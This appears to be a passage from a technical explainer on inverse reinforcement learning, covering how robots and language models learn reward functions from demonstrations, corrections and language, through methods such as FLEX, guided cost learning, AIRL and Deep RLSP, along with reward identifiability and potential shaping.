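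Even with clear instructions, about 21% of the numbers the language model marked as relevant were not, although it never missed one that was. With vague instructions such as "stay away", the share of wrong marks rose to 47%. Hwang and colleagues therefore gave another language model the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, and asked it what the person must have meant. Its suggestions included the right meaning 76.4% of the time, and the share of wrong marks fell to 30%.

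Hwang and colleagues' method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than one that uses the instruction only as an extra input, for a similar result. On a real arm, they collected 1,200 demonstrations of 50 different preferences. When the robot picked the best path under the learned reward, that path's average shortfall from the truly best one was 44.8% smaller than with the simpler method, and 59.4% smaller when the marks were perfect. Language helped by narrowing down information the robot already had, so if the dog's position isn't among the 19 numbers, no instruction about the dog can change the reward correctly.

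### Adding, generalising and masking

The owner can also watch the robot's planned path and type what is wrong with it. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* presents FLEX, which turns such comments into changes to the feature list. Suppose the robot is carrying coffee and its list includes the distance to a wooden bowl. If the owner types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX makes up to three changes to the list, in a fixed order.

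- **Add.** A language model judges whether the current list can express the comment. If not, it proposes one new feature, here the distance to the laptop, and writes code for it.
- **Generalise.** The model works out the purpose of the comment and broadens any feature that is too narrow for that purpose. Distance to the laptop becomes distance to electronics.
- **Mask.** The model considers each feature in turn and removes the irrelevant ones, such as the distance to the bowl.

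Masking comes last so that the model judges the features in their final form. Demonstrations then determine the weights by a maximum entropy fit.

Generalising depends on somebody having written a description of each object. In the coffee task, the laptop and the phone are both described as "metal" and "electronic". If the owner avoids both devices in the demonstrations, either property fits equally well, but a robot that chose "metal" would also avoid spoons. The word "spill" is a good reason to choose "electronic".

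A sequence of five scenes shows how errors can build up and how a person might fix them.

1. Only the bowl is on the table. The user thinks it matters and tells the robot to go near it, so FLEX adds a feature for it.
2. A laptop appears, and the user says not to spill on it. FLEX adds the laptop.
3. The bowl is now next to the laptop, so the bowl feature pulls the coffee towards the laptop. The user says to ignore the bowl, and FLEX masks it.
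4. A phone lies next to the laptop. By avoiding the laptop, the robot also avoids the phone, and the user is satisfied.
5. The laptop is gone, and the robot carries coffee over the phone. The user objects, and FLEX broadens the laptop feature to all electronics.

FLEX often doesn't need all these comments. In simulations of this task and two similar ones, it learned the right reward after one or two corrections and kept doing well in the other scenes. The other methods got worse as irrelevant features accumulated.

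The researchers also tested each combination of changes separately in seven navigation scenarios, using the same scale from 0 to 1. They compared FLEX with three alternatives: ALGAE, which can only add features; a method that starts from a very long list and can only mask features; and a single prompt that rewrites the whole list. All four used GPT-4o.

| Changes needed | FLEX | Add only (ALGAE) | Mask only | Single prompt |
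|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalise | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalise | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Generalise and mask | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

The single prompt could in principle make any of these changes, but it did worst on the simplest task, so dividing the work into steps helped. In separate trials, the adding step went wrong 8.6% of the time, the generalising step 5.7% and the masking step 3.8%. If these errors were independent, about one comment in six would lead to at least one wrong change.

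The researchers built the scenarios around the three changes that FLEX can make, so the results are good evidence that each change is useful but not that these three are enough. In the kitchen test described earlier, "distance to the stove" had the right name but measured the distance to the stove's centre. FLEX's prompts list the features by name, so the language model would probably classify a complaint about the stove as already covered and leave the faulty formula in place. Bobu and Peng similarly think that a robot with learned features should work out whether a feature is missing or just badly learned before it asks for help.

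Twelve people also tried FLEX, ALGAE and the mask-only method in person, typing five corrections for each while watching a simulated arm. They rated FLEX above ALGAE for performing the task (p = 0.035), understanding what they wanted (p = 0.006) and avoiding unintended changes (p = 0.047). FLEX's ratings differed significantly from the mask-only method's only for understanding (p = 0.031). Ratings for ease of use did not differ significantly. The researchers later combined typed corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX had learned the right reward by the end of each sequence.

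### How far to generalise

Broadening a feature requires guessing what the owner wants. If her phone is waterproof, she may want the robot to protect only the laptop, and a robot that avoids all electronics will take unnecessary detours. *GIFT* (2026) uses a similar idea to apply a learned reward to new objects, based on whether they are equivalent given the purpose of the demonstrations. In tests on four tabletop tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, this worked better than comparing the objects' appearance or descriptions. But language models sometimes describe the same purpose more broadly or narrowly, which changes which objects count as similar.

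The right breadth can also depend on the situation. The owner might mind a tilted cup only when it is near something that coffee would damage. In *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), a learned function takes the tilt and the rest of the state and returns an adjusted tilt value between 0 and 1. The reward weights still determine how much tilt matters compared with other features, so the robot can learn how context affects the tilt feature without changing these trade-offs.

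### A better list can still have the wrong weights

FLEX uses the owner's words to choose features but not to set their weights. If she types "stay even further away from the laptop", FLEX has no direct way to increase the penalty. The example code in its prompt also counts only distances within 0.4 metres of an object. If the language model copies that limit, no weight will make the robot stay 0.6 metres away.

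The earlier choice between routes C and D shows how much the weights matter. D is longer and passes the laptop, so the owner would almost never take it. The table shows how often the robot takes D if it starts its weights at zero and fits them to her trips in the first room.

| Feature list | Robot takes D |
|---|---|
| Length and carpet | 89% |
| Length, carpet and laptop | 72% |
| Length and laptop | 67% |
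| Length and laptop, with no reward allowed for extra length | 20% |

Adding the laptop and masking the carpet gives the robot exactly the right features, but it still takes the wrong route two times in three because it can't separate the two weights using only her trips in one room. The largest improvement comes from telling it that she doesn't enjoy walking further, a fact about the weights that she could easily have mentioned.

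### When people can't supply the feature

All methods that rely on corrections need somebody to notice the fault. In the fourth scene of the coffee sequence, the robot's behaviour could not have revealed it, because a reward that depended only on the laptop would produce the same path as one that depended on all electronics. The user could find the error by reading the feature list, or by moving the laptop away and watching whether the path changes.

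The twelve people in the FLEX study had more help than a typical robot owner would. The researchers told them what the robot was supposed to prefer and let them replay an ideal path next to the current one, so the study tested whether people can describe a difference they have been shown. Without that help, people may pick the wrong feature. The user in the first coffee scene thought the bowl mattered, and in Merker and colleagues' experiments, people who watched a robot often misjudged which feature it was getting wrong.

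A language model can catch some of these mistakes, but doing so makes it less useful to people with unusual preferences. A bowl normally has nothing to do with delivering coffee, so a sceptical model would have been right to ignore the first comment. But it would also ignore an owner who does want her coffee carried close to the bowl so that she can drop a sugar cube into the cup as it passes. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* acknowledges that FLEX handles widely shared preferences easily but breaks down for personal or counterintuitive ones. A model newer than GPT-4o would probably write better code and make fewer mistakes, but it would still have no information about the sugar unless she mentioned it.

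Feature traces rely less on common sense, since the network learns whatever order the person demonstrates. They also suit preferences that are hard to put into words. For example, one of FERL's test features involved keeping the gripper further from a person's front than from their sides. But the person still has to know what they are trying to teach.

Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, think that people shouldn't have to engineer features for every new task. Their robot trains a neural reward to score a person's demonstrations and corrections above slightly altered versions of the same movements, and to match the person's rankings of the robot's attempts. Someone teaching it to attach a chair leg doesn't have to mention the leg's angle, but the robot then has to learn from the movements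 and rankings alone that the angle matters.

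## Learning the features or the whole reward with neural networks

A neural network can compute a reward directly from raw measurements, such as the angles of a robot's joints or a map of the room, so nobody has to specify the features. Some researchers train one network to produce the whole reward. Others first train an encoder, a network that compresses the raw state into a short list of numbers, and then fit linear weights to those numbers as they would with hand-specified features.

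### How the gradient reaches a network

For a linear reward, the likelihood gradient is the demonstrated feature average minus the predicted one. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the chain rule to separate the part that depends on behaviour from the part that depends on the form of the reward:

gradient = Σ (Dᴰ(s) − D(s)) × ∂r(s)/∂θ, summed over states s.

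Here Dᴰ(s) is how often the demonstrator visits state s, and D(s) is how often the current model does. If the reward is linear, ∂r(s)/∂θ is the feature list φ(s), and the formula gives the usual gradient. If the reward is a network, backpropagation gives ∂r(s)/∂θ. Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate how each weight in a network affects its output.

The owner in the earlier example avoids her laptop only when her cup is full, which separate weights on the laptop and the cup can't express. She chooses between two equally long routes, one of which passes the laptop, and her cup is full on half of her trips. She passes the laptop on 8% of trips with a full cup and 50% of trips with an empty one. The best linear reward gives the laptop a weight of −0.89, which predicts that she passes it on 29% of trips whether or not her cup is full.

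A network can contain a hidden unit such as max(0, laptop + full − 1), which equals 1 only when both properties are present. If the unit's output weight w starts at zero, the model passes the laptop on half of the full-cup trips, and the gradient for w is ½ × (0.08 − 0.50) = −0.21. Training lowers w to −2.39, where the model reproduces both percentages. The designer doesn't have to supply this unit, because once w is no longer zero, backpropagation also adjusts the numbers inside the unit, so the network can form the combination during training.

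Wulfmeier and colleagues tested this on small grids, with computer-generated demonstrations in which 30% of the actions were random. In the objectworld that Levine and colleagues had used for their Gaussian process, the network needed more demonstrations to do as well as the Gaussian process. The network was also slightly more likely to fit irrelevant colours.

It did better in a new test called Binaryworld, where every cell is red or blue. A cell's reward is positive if exactly four of the nine cells in its 3 by 3 neighbourhood are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. No weighted sum of the nine colours can express this, because one more blue cell would have to matter differently each time. If the rewards are 1 and −1 and n is the number of blue cells, a network needs only four hidden units:

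r = max(0, n − 3) − 3 max(0, n − 4) + 3 max(0, n − 5) − max(0, n − 6).

The Gaussian process performed poorly because it assumes that similar neighbourhoods have similar rewards, while here two neighbourhoods that differ in one cell can have the best and worst rewards. Wulfmeier and colleagues calculate that Choi and Kim's method, which builds features from combinations of properties, would need 512 combinations.

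In a final test, they removed the prepared features, such as the distance to each colour, and gave the network only a map of which object was in which cell. Convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position on a map, had to learn the spatial relationships. The network needed more demonstrations, but its performance approached what it had achieved with the prepared features. Those features were ideal for these grids, so the network could at best match that performance without them.

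### Sampling paths instead of planning

Deep MaxEnt IRL still has to plan across every state after each change to the network. A robot arm has infinitely many states, and its designer may not know how the objects it touches will move. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, replaced the planning with trial runs on the robot. Their method learns a cost c, which is a negative reward, and starts from the path formula:

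P(path) = exp(−c(path)) / Z.

The difficulty is Z, the sum of exp(−c) over every possible path. Guided cost learning estimates it from M sampled paths:

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(−c(pathⱼ)) / q(pathⱼ), summed over samples j,

where q is the probability that the robot's controller produces that path. Dividing by q corrects for the controller's habits. In the earlier example with routes of 10, 12 and 14 metres, suppose the controller takes each route a third of the time. With a cost of 0.42 per metre, a sampled 14-metre trip should count about a fifth as much as a 10-metre one. The weighted average is then 11 metres, as the model requires, while an unweighted average would be 12. Finn and colleagues found that leaving out these weights stopped the method from recovering good costs.

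The estimate is poor if the controller rarely takes the paths that the current cost favours. The method therefore improves the controller and the cost together.

1. Run the current controller a few times and add the paths to the collection.
2. Adjust the cost network so that the demonstrations become more probable compared with the weighted samples.
3. Improve the controller slightly under the new cost, and go back to step 1.

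The researchers gave 25 to 30 demonstrations per task by guiding the arm of a PR2, a two-armed robot, by hand. One task was to put a plate gently into a dish rack. Their own handwritten cost function had produced a fast, aggressive movement that cracked a plate. Guided cost learning succeeded every time, even when the robot reused the learned cost for new positions in the rack, while an earlier sampling method never succeeded.

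The other task was to pour almonds into a cup, and the results were more mixed.

| Method | Successful pours |
|---|---|
| Guided cost learning, cost and controller trained together for the new cup position | 84.7% |
| Guided cost learning, earlier cost reused to train a new controller | 34% |
| Earlier sampling method with a network cost | 10% |
| Guided cost learning with a linear cost | 0% |

The linear cost failed completely, so the network's flexibility was necessary. But a learned cost that works only 34% of the time in a new position has captured little of what the demonstrator wanted in general. Finn and colleagues say that on complex tasks the learned costs tend to fit only near the sampled paths, and they suggest keeping the controller and discarding the cost. That is sensible if the goal is to pour almonds, but it leaves no cost to examine for evidence of the demonstrator's preferences.

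### A discriminator and a state-only reward

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to learn a reward that people could reuse. They found that comparing whole paths gave noisy estimates, so their method, adversarial IRL (AIRL), compares single steps. It trains a discriminator, a network that estimates the probability that a step came from the demonstrator and not from the robot:

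D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s)).

The robot's current policy supplies π, and the network learns f. Training alternates between improving the discriminator and improving the policy so that its steps look more like the demonstrator's. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π, so the robot maximises f plus an entropy bonus. GRACE, which writes rewards as programs, later used this form of discriminator.

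Training ends when the discriminator can no longer distinguish the demonstrations from the learned policy's behaviour, so D is ½ everywhere. At that point, f(s, a) equals log π(a | s) for the demonstrator's policy. This is the reward described earlier, which fits any behaviour perfectly but only restates how often the demonstrator takes each action.

Such a reward can fail when the environment changes. Suppose a corridor has two doors and the owner always uses the left one because it leads to her desk. A reward for stepping left explains her behaviour perfectly, but if somebody locks that door, the robot will keep earning reward by stepping towards it. AIRL therefore divides f into two parts:

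f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function h accounts for the benefit of getting closer to the desk. Without discounting, its terms cancel along a route and leave only h at the end minus h at the start, so h doesn't affect the choice between routes with the same endpoints. The function g is the reward to keep. It depends only on the state, so it can't include a bonus for stepping left. Fu and colleagues prove that if outcomes are certain and the true reward also depends only on the state, ideal training makes g equal to the true reward plus a constant.

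The proof also requires a chain of links between every pair of states in the environment, where two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state. A chessboard on which every move changes the colour of the square fails this condition, because links only join squares of the same colour. Allowing the agent to stand still fixes this.

In one test, a simulated agent learned to reach a goal by going round the left side of a wall, and the researchers then moved the opening to the right. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. In another test, a four-legged robot learned to run before the researchers shrank and disabled two of its legs. When trained on the state-only reward, the robot turned to face forwards and crawled on its two remaining legs. It scored 130, compared with 316 for training on the true reward and −59 for a policy copied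 with GAIL, an imitation method.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, although researchers still use AIRL as a comparison. The state-only restriction still matters because it rules out preferences about actions, such as the Pittsburgh taxi drivers' dislike of left turns. When the task was only to imitate a simulated running robot, the state-only version of AIRL scored 892 and the unrestricted version scored 1,840. The state-only version probably scored lower because the robot's true reward includes motor effort, which depends on the action.

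### Inferring weights from a single state

Learning an encoder first and then linear weights is useful when there is too little behaviour to train a whole reward. In an extreme case, a robot has no demonstrations and must infer what people want from how they left a room.

In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) worked out how to do this with features a person had already listed. Their example is a vase that is still intact when a household robot arrives. If a careless person would break the vase on one trip in ten, it would have only a 12% chance of surviving twenty trips, so finding it intact is good evidence that the people in the house were careful.

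Their method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), considers every sequence of actions that could have led to the observed state. It treats each sequence as a demonstration, calculates its MCE IRL gradient, and averages the gradients according to how probable each sequence is under the current weights. The robot then adds the inferred reward to the one its designer specified, with a number λ controlling the balance between them.

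The researchers tested RLSP in small grid worlds against two methods for avoiding side effects. One penalised any change in the features, and the other penalised actions that made states harder to reach.

| What the robot had to do | RLSP | Penalise changes | Penalise unreachable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on its way to a door | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Also avoid a moving toy train | Succeeded | Failed | Succeeded |
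| Pick apples, after finding two in a basket | Succeeded | Failed | Failed |
| Put a new battery in the train without being told to | Succeeded | Failed | Failed |
| Avoid a vase far from the person's route | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded |

The apple and battery tasks show the advantage of inferring preferences, since a robot that only avoids changes won't pick apples. In the last task, the person would never have walked near the vase, so finding it intact was no evidence of whether she cared about it. RLSP did avoid this vase when the researchers no longer specified her starting position, because it then considered positions from which she would have passed the vase.

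The inference also depends on how long the robot assumes the person has been acting. Two apples in a basket suggest that she wants apples if she had only a few minutes to collect them, but if she had a hundred time steps, she probably didn't want them much. Some preferences leave no evidence. Shah and colleagues point out that people want oxygen in the air, but they did nothing to put it there, so RLSP would not infer that they want it.

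In these tests, the designers forgot to mention the vase in the robot's reward, but they listed "number of broken vases" as a feature. RLSP can supply a missing weight only for a feature that is already listed.

### Replacing the list with an encoder

*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to simulated robots, where nobody can list every possible past. Its method, Deep RLSP, learns the features separately instead of training a network to produce the whole reward. A single observed state contains too little information to choose the features, so such a network could give that exact state a reward of 1 and everything else 0.

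1. Let the robot act, usually at random, and record what happens.
2. Train an encoder to compress each recorded state into a few numbers from which a second network can rebuild it. These numbers become the features.
3. Train a model that runs the environment backwards and guesses the previous state from an action and its result.
4. Train a policy for the current reward weights, and a backwards version of it that guesses which action led to a state.
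5. Simulate backwards from the observed state for T steps. From the states where these simulated pasts begin, simulate forwards with the current policy.
6. Add a small multiple of the difference, backward feature totals minus forward ones, to the weights. Increase T when the difference is small, and go back to step 4.

The last step is close to the MCE IRL gradient, with the simulated pasts in place of demonstrations. If the current weights favoured breaking the vase, it would break in the forward simulations but not in the backward ones, so the update would lower the reward for breaking it.

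Lindner and colleagues compared the method with a much simpler one, which keeps the encoder but just rewards states whose features resemble those of the observed state. The table gives average scores when each method received one state from a well-trained robot. (GAIL also received the action taken there and the state that followed.)

| Task | Deep RLSP | Resemble the observed state | GAIL | Trained on the true reward |
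|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | 303 | 6 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Run forwards | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 | 13,236 |
| Run backwards | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 | 13,361 |
| Hop, with a penalty for falling | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 | 3,363 |

The simple method did better on three of the four tasks, although the scores for running forwards varied a lot between runs. It did well partly because a state includes speeds as well as positions, so a single state can show which way the robot is running. On these tasks, simulating the past added nothing to what the encoder provided.

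Simulation was more useful for two skills without an obvious reward. From one state of a robot balancing on its front leg, Deep RLSP learned to balance and hop slowly forwards, though it sometimes fell. It needed about 50 states to learn a jumping skill. None of the simpler methods produced policies that looked like the original skills. The researchers made these judgements by watching videos, because their attempt to measure similarity was inconclusive.

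Lindner and colleagues went back to the handwritten features for the grid worlds with the vase. They explain that training an encoder doesn't teach it to single out the cells that contain doors, because only the person's goals make those cells special. This is a general weakness of learning the features first, because an encoder that learns to rebuild states will keep whatever accounts for most of the variation between them, which may not include what the person cares about. A small vase takes up very little of a picture of a room, so leaving it out barely affects the rebuilt picture.

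### Separating the goal from the circumstances

A designer can also train the encoder to ignore particular differences. *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) uses this idea to combine parts of several demonstrations. For example, a robot might have expert demonstrations of carrying coffee with a strong motor and of tidying up with a weak one, but none of carrying coffee with the weak motor, which it now has to do.

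ConTraIRL trains one encoder for the dynamics, such as the motor, and another for the goal. The goal encoder learns to give similar outputs for expert states that share a goal and a phase of the task, such as "walking" or "running", even when the dynamics differ. It learns to give different outputs when the goal or phase differs. The dynamics encoder does the same with the roles reversed. The reward is then

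r(s) = Φd(s)·zd + Φg(s)·zg,

where Φd and Φg are the two encoders' outputs, and zd and zg are their averages over expert states in the same phase. During training, the encoders also learn to separate the experts' states from the robot's, while the policy tries to close the gap.

In theory, the final policy matches the experts' average encoder outputs in every phase. This is feature matching with six learned numbers, four for the dynamics and two for the goal, instead of a person's list. The result assumes that each encoder completely ignores the other factor. The researchers tested this assumption by training small classifiers on the encoders' outputs. A classifier identified the goal from the dynamics encoder's output 43.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so the separation was good but incomplete.

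On four simulated robots, ConTraIRL achieved 93% to 97% of the expert's score with new combinations of dynamics and goals. The next best method achieved 89% to 92%. When ConTraIRL used a single encoder for both dynamics and goals, its score fell to 27% to 59% on the three robots tested, which is strong evidence for separating them. In simulated care tasks, such as feeding a person while avoiding a pillar, ConTraIRL succeeded 62% of the time, while the best alternative succeeded 31% of the time.

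However, for each new combination, the method received a random 20% of the states from one expert run. On the simulated HalfCheetah robot, its score was 95% with these examples, 53% with half as many and 4% with none. Gui and colleagues say that transfer without any examples is outside the scope of their work. The method also needs labels for the dynamics, goal and phase of every expert state. A clustering method recovered the dynamics labels with 95.6% accuracy, but this required knowing how many kinds of dynamics there were and being able to collect test states from each. Someone still has to decide which differences between situations matter to the goal and write the labels accordingly.

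### Rewards inside language models

Language models already contain a learned encoder. A model converts text into hidden states, which are lists of often thousands of numbers, and uses them to predict the next word. Researchers can use these numbers as features.

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set out the connection to IRL. The prompt x is the state and the response y is the action. Fine-tuning starts from an existing model π₀ and changes the probability of each response according to its reward:

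π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / (the sum of the same expression over all responses).

The number β controls how far the model may move from π₀. If β is 1, a response with a reward of 2 becomes 7.4 times as likely relative to a response with a reward of zero. If β is 1 and π₀ gives every response the same probability, the formula is MCE IRL for a single decision. Learning from example responses means finding the reward that makes them most probable. When that reward is linear in features, the fitted model matches the average features of the examples, as in ordinary MCE IRL, but stays as close as possible to π₀ instead of being as random as possible.

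The sum covers every response the model could write, so nobody can calculate it directly. Zeng and colleagues note that the approach assumes complete knowledge of the available choices. Comparing responses avoids this problem, because the sum cancels if the probability that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference in reward. Any constant added to all the rewards for a prompt also cancels, so the reward is unique only once somebody fixes its value for one response.

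Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, apply the idea to models that have already been fine-tuned. Their aim is to recover the reward that a model's training has taught it to pursue. They collect pairs of responses from a model before and after training to make it less toxic, and treat the later response as the preferred one. The reward is

R(y) = θ·h(y),

where h(y) is the response's hidden state in a pretrained model whose weights stay fixed. This is the classic linear reward, with hidden states in place of the list.

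Many values of θ rank all the pairs correctly. To narrow them down, the method concentrates on "failures", which are pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. It fits a second set of weights to these pairs and requires a larger gap between the two rewards in each pair. Patel and colleagues prove that this requirement reduces the set of possible weights. The result is weaker than it sounds, because doubling θ doubles every gap. Almost any direction of θ that ranked the pairs correctly can therefore meet the stricter requirement if θ is long enough. The requirement affects the direction mainly through the penalty on large weights.

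The practical results are more persuasive. Patel and colleagues used the recovered reward to fine-tune the original model again, and this reduced toxicity nearly as much as using the true reward. But the recovered reward may not measure only toxicity. If the first round of training had also made responses shorter, every pair would differ in length as well, and θ could reward shortness just as the coffee robot's weights rewarded carpet.

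### What a network can and can't recover

The best argument for networks is that designers forget features. If the raw state includes the position of every object, a network can learn that the laptop matters even though nobody listed it. It can also learn the shape of a preference, such as how quickly the owner's discomfort grows as the cup gets closer. The pouring experiment shows that this flexibility is sometimes necessary, since the linear cost received the same inputs as the network and never succeeded.

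But a neural network that can express the right reward may not find it. In one of Finn and colleagues' simulations, which involved inserting a peg into a hole, the cost network had about 16,000 parameters and learned from at most 32 demonstrations. Each demonstration contains many time steps, but the demonstrations mostly cover the same few movements. Deep MaxEnt IRL also had trouble finding the right reward when Bobu and colleagues compared it with learning from feature traces.

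A network also drops the linear reward's useful assumption that the effects of features add up. Suppose the robot has learned accurate rewards for three routes of equal length: 0 for a bare floor, 0 for carpet and −2.39 for a bare floor beside the laptop. A linear reward must then give −2.39 to a carpeted route of the same length beside the laptop. A network could give this route −10 or +10 and still fit the other three rewards. This freedom helps if the effects interact, as they did with the full cup, but otherwise the robot needs demonstrations of many more combinations.

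The error is also harder for a person to notice. A positive weight on "length" looks wrong immediately, but a weight on the 900th number in a hidden state means nothing by itself. Researchers can train a classifier to check what information a representation contains, as Gui and colleagues did. The classifier might find that a hidden state contains the length of a response, but it wouldn't show whether the reward uses that information.

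### Where the designer's choices go

People who use a network still make assumptions about what matters, but they make them in the inputs, architecture, regulariser and training data.

The inputs limit what the reward can depend on. In the almond experiment, Finn and colleagues gave the robot features that an encoder had learned from camera images instead of the position of the target cup, so the cost could depend on that position only if those features captured it. They also tried to learn a cost directly from the pixels, but found the problem too underdetermined for this to work.

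A network's architecture can exclude a preference even when the input contains the relevant information. Two layers of 3 by 3 filters only combine information from up to two cells away in each direction, so if the later layers look at one cell at a time, the reward can't include a rule about objects three cells away. Guided cost learning fixed the penalty on motor effort by hand, so the demonstrations couldn't change it. AIRL's state-only reward is also a choice of architecture.

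Many rewards can fit the demonstrations, and the regulariser determines which one the method returns. Finn and colleagues penalised costs that changed unevenly over time by squaring the difference between each change and the next. Suppose the owner minds the robot being on the rug but not near it, so that the costs of four successive steps are 0, 0, 5 and 5. The penalty is 5² + 5² = 50. If the cost instead rises evenly from 0 to 5 over the four steps, the penalty is zero. The regulariser therefore favours a reward in which the cost starts to rise before the robot reaches the rug. A second penalty discouraged the cost from rising during a demonstration, which suits a task like inserting a plate but not a trip in which the cost has to rise before it falls.

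The data used to learn the features can matter even before anyone demonstrates the task. Deep RLSP usually learned its features from random actions, but a pendulum falls over almost at once under random actions, so the backwards model never learned what balancing looked like. Lindner and colleagues had to add recordings from an expert that could already balance it. The coffee robot has a similar problem with accidents. If no recording shows coffee on the laptop, nothing in the training data leads an encoder to represent it, and the owner's weights will have no feature to apply to.

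## Testing a learned reward before relying on it

Even with the right features, the coffee robot's weights can remain uncertain. In the original room, the short route was wet one time in five, and the owner took it on 70% of trips. Puddle-neutral weights of −0.42 on length and +0.04 on wet floors reproduce that 70%, but so do puddle-averse weights of −0.5 and −0.76. The designer has to test both sets somewhere else to tell them apart.

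### A room where the short route is always wet

Suppose a pipe starts to leak, so the short route is now certain to be wet. The long route is still dry but three times as long.

| | Puddle-neutral (−0.42, +0.04) | Puddle-averse (−0.5, −0.76) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the short route | −0.38 | −1.26 |
| Value of the long route | −1.26 | −1.50 |
| Predicted share of short trips | 71% | 56% |

The two sets of weights now give different predictions, so a demonstration in this room can distinguish between them. The difference in value between the routes is −2θ₁ + θ₂, where θ₁ is the weight on length and θ₂ the weight on wet floors. If the owner takes the short route on 56% of her trips here, that difference must be log(0.56/0.44), or 0.24. In the original room, −2θ₁ + 0.2θ₂ was 0.85. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.8θ₂ = −0.61, so θ₂ is −0.76 and θ₁ is −0.5.

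A single trip is weak evidence, though, because a long trip is only 1.5 times as probable under the puddle-averse weights as under the puddle-neutral ones. If the puddle-averse weights are right, it takes about 60 trips in the new room for the evidence to favour them by twenty to one on average. Even after 40 trips in each room, the standard error of the wet-floor weight is about 0.59.

The gap between 71% and 56% can matter when the available routes change. With the current routes, a robot that maximises reward would take the short one under both sets of weights. If someone clears a dry route of length 2, the robot would still take the wet route under the puddle-neutral weights (a reward of −0.38 against −0.84), but it would take the dry one under the puddle-averse weights (−1.00 against −1.26).

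Some rooms are much better tests than others. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) has the learner choose where to request the next demonstration. The learner first tries each available environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the weights. It then repeatedly picks the environment that gives the most information, measured by the curvature of the fitting objective, about what earlier demonstrations left uncertain. At the puddle-averse weights, the always-wet room has about twenty times as much curvature along the undetermined direction, (1, 10), as a room where both routes are always dry.

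In the reported experiments, this method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. It suits cases where the environment is easy to change but demonstrations are hard to collect, such as a laboratory that can adjust an object's friction but needs a skilled operator for each recording.

### Potential shaping

In the original room, adding 1 to the weight on length and 10 to the weight on wet floors raises the expected reward of both routes by 3, so the owner's choices stay the same. In tasks with several steps, the same thing can happen in a less obvious way, called potential shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

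r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

For example, suppose the owner can be in the hall or at her desk, and at each step she either stays or moves. She gets a reward of 1 for each step she stays at the desk. Let γ be 0.9, Φ(hall) be 0 and Φ(desk) be 10.

| Step | Original reward | Shaping adds | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall to desk | 0 | +9 | 9 |
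| Stay at the desk | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Desk to hall | 0 | −10 | −10 |

Under the original reward, she enjoys being at her desk, whereas under the shaped one she enjoys arriving and hates leaving. But if she walks to the desk and stays there for good, her discounted total is 9 under both rewards. The causal entropy model also predicts the same behaviour for both, including that she moves from the hall to the desk 67% of the time.

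The difference matters if the robot uses the reward elsewhere. Suppose the designer has stored the shaped reward as 9 points for the action of going to the desk, and the door between the rooms starts to stick, so that only one push in ten opens it. A robot at the desk would then do best to pay the 10 points for leaving and go back to pushing the door at 9 points a push. With the original reward, it would stay at the desk. (If the 9 points depended on actually arriving, the sticking door would cause no trouble.)

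### What identifies a reward

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out every reward that fits a given policy under the causal entropy model. With the entropy weight set to 1, they are

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′), summed over next states s′,

where v can be any function of the state. Setting v to zero gives the earlier reward log π. The formula has one free number per state, so even a perfect record of the policy leaves as many unknowns as there are states. A feature list reduces this freedom, because most choices of v produce rewards that the features can't express. The wet-floor example shows that some of it can survive.

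A second discount factor can remove the ambiguity. If the owner cared less about the future, with γ at 0.5, the original reward in the hall example would predict that she moves to the desk 59% of the time, and the shaped reward 99%. Cao and colleagues prove that two discount factors or two environments determine the reward up to an added constant if they differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) helps explain their condition. Identification fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second would change the reward in exactly the same way.

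One environment is sometimes enough to identify the reward. If the task has a known deadline and the reward doesn't change over time, behaviour near the deadline mostly reflects immediate rewards, while earlier behaviour also reflects future rewards. Cao and colleagues show that comparing the two can identify the reward, provided the agent can reach every state and its actions vary its path enough. They also give precise conditions for identifying rewards that depend only on the state, the restriction that adversarial IRL uses.

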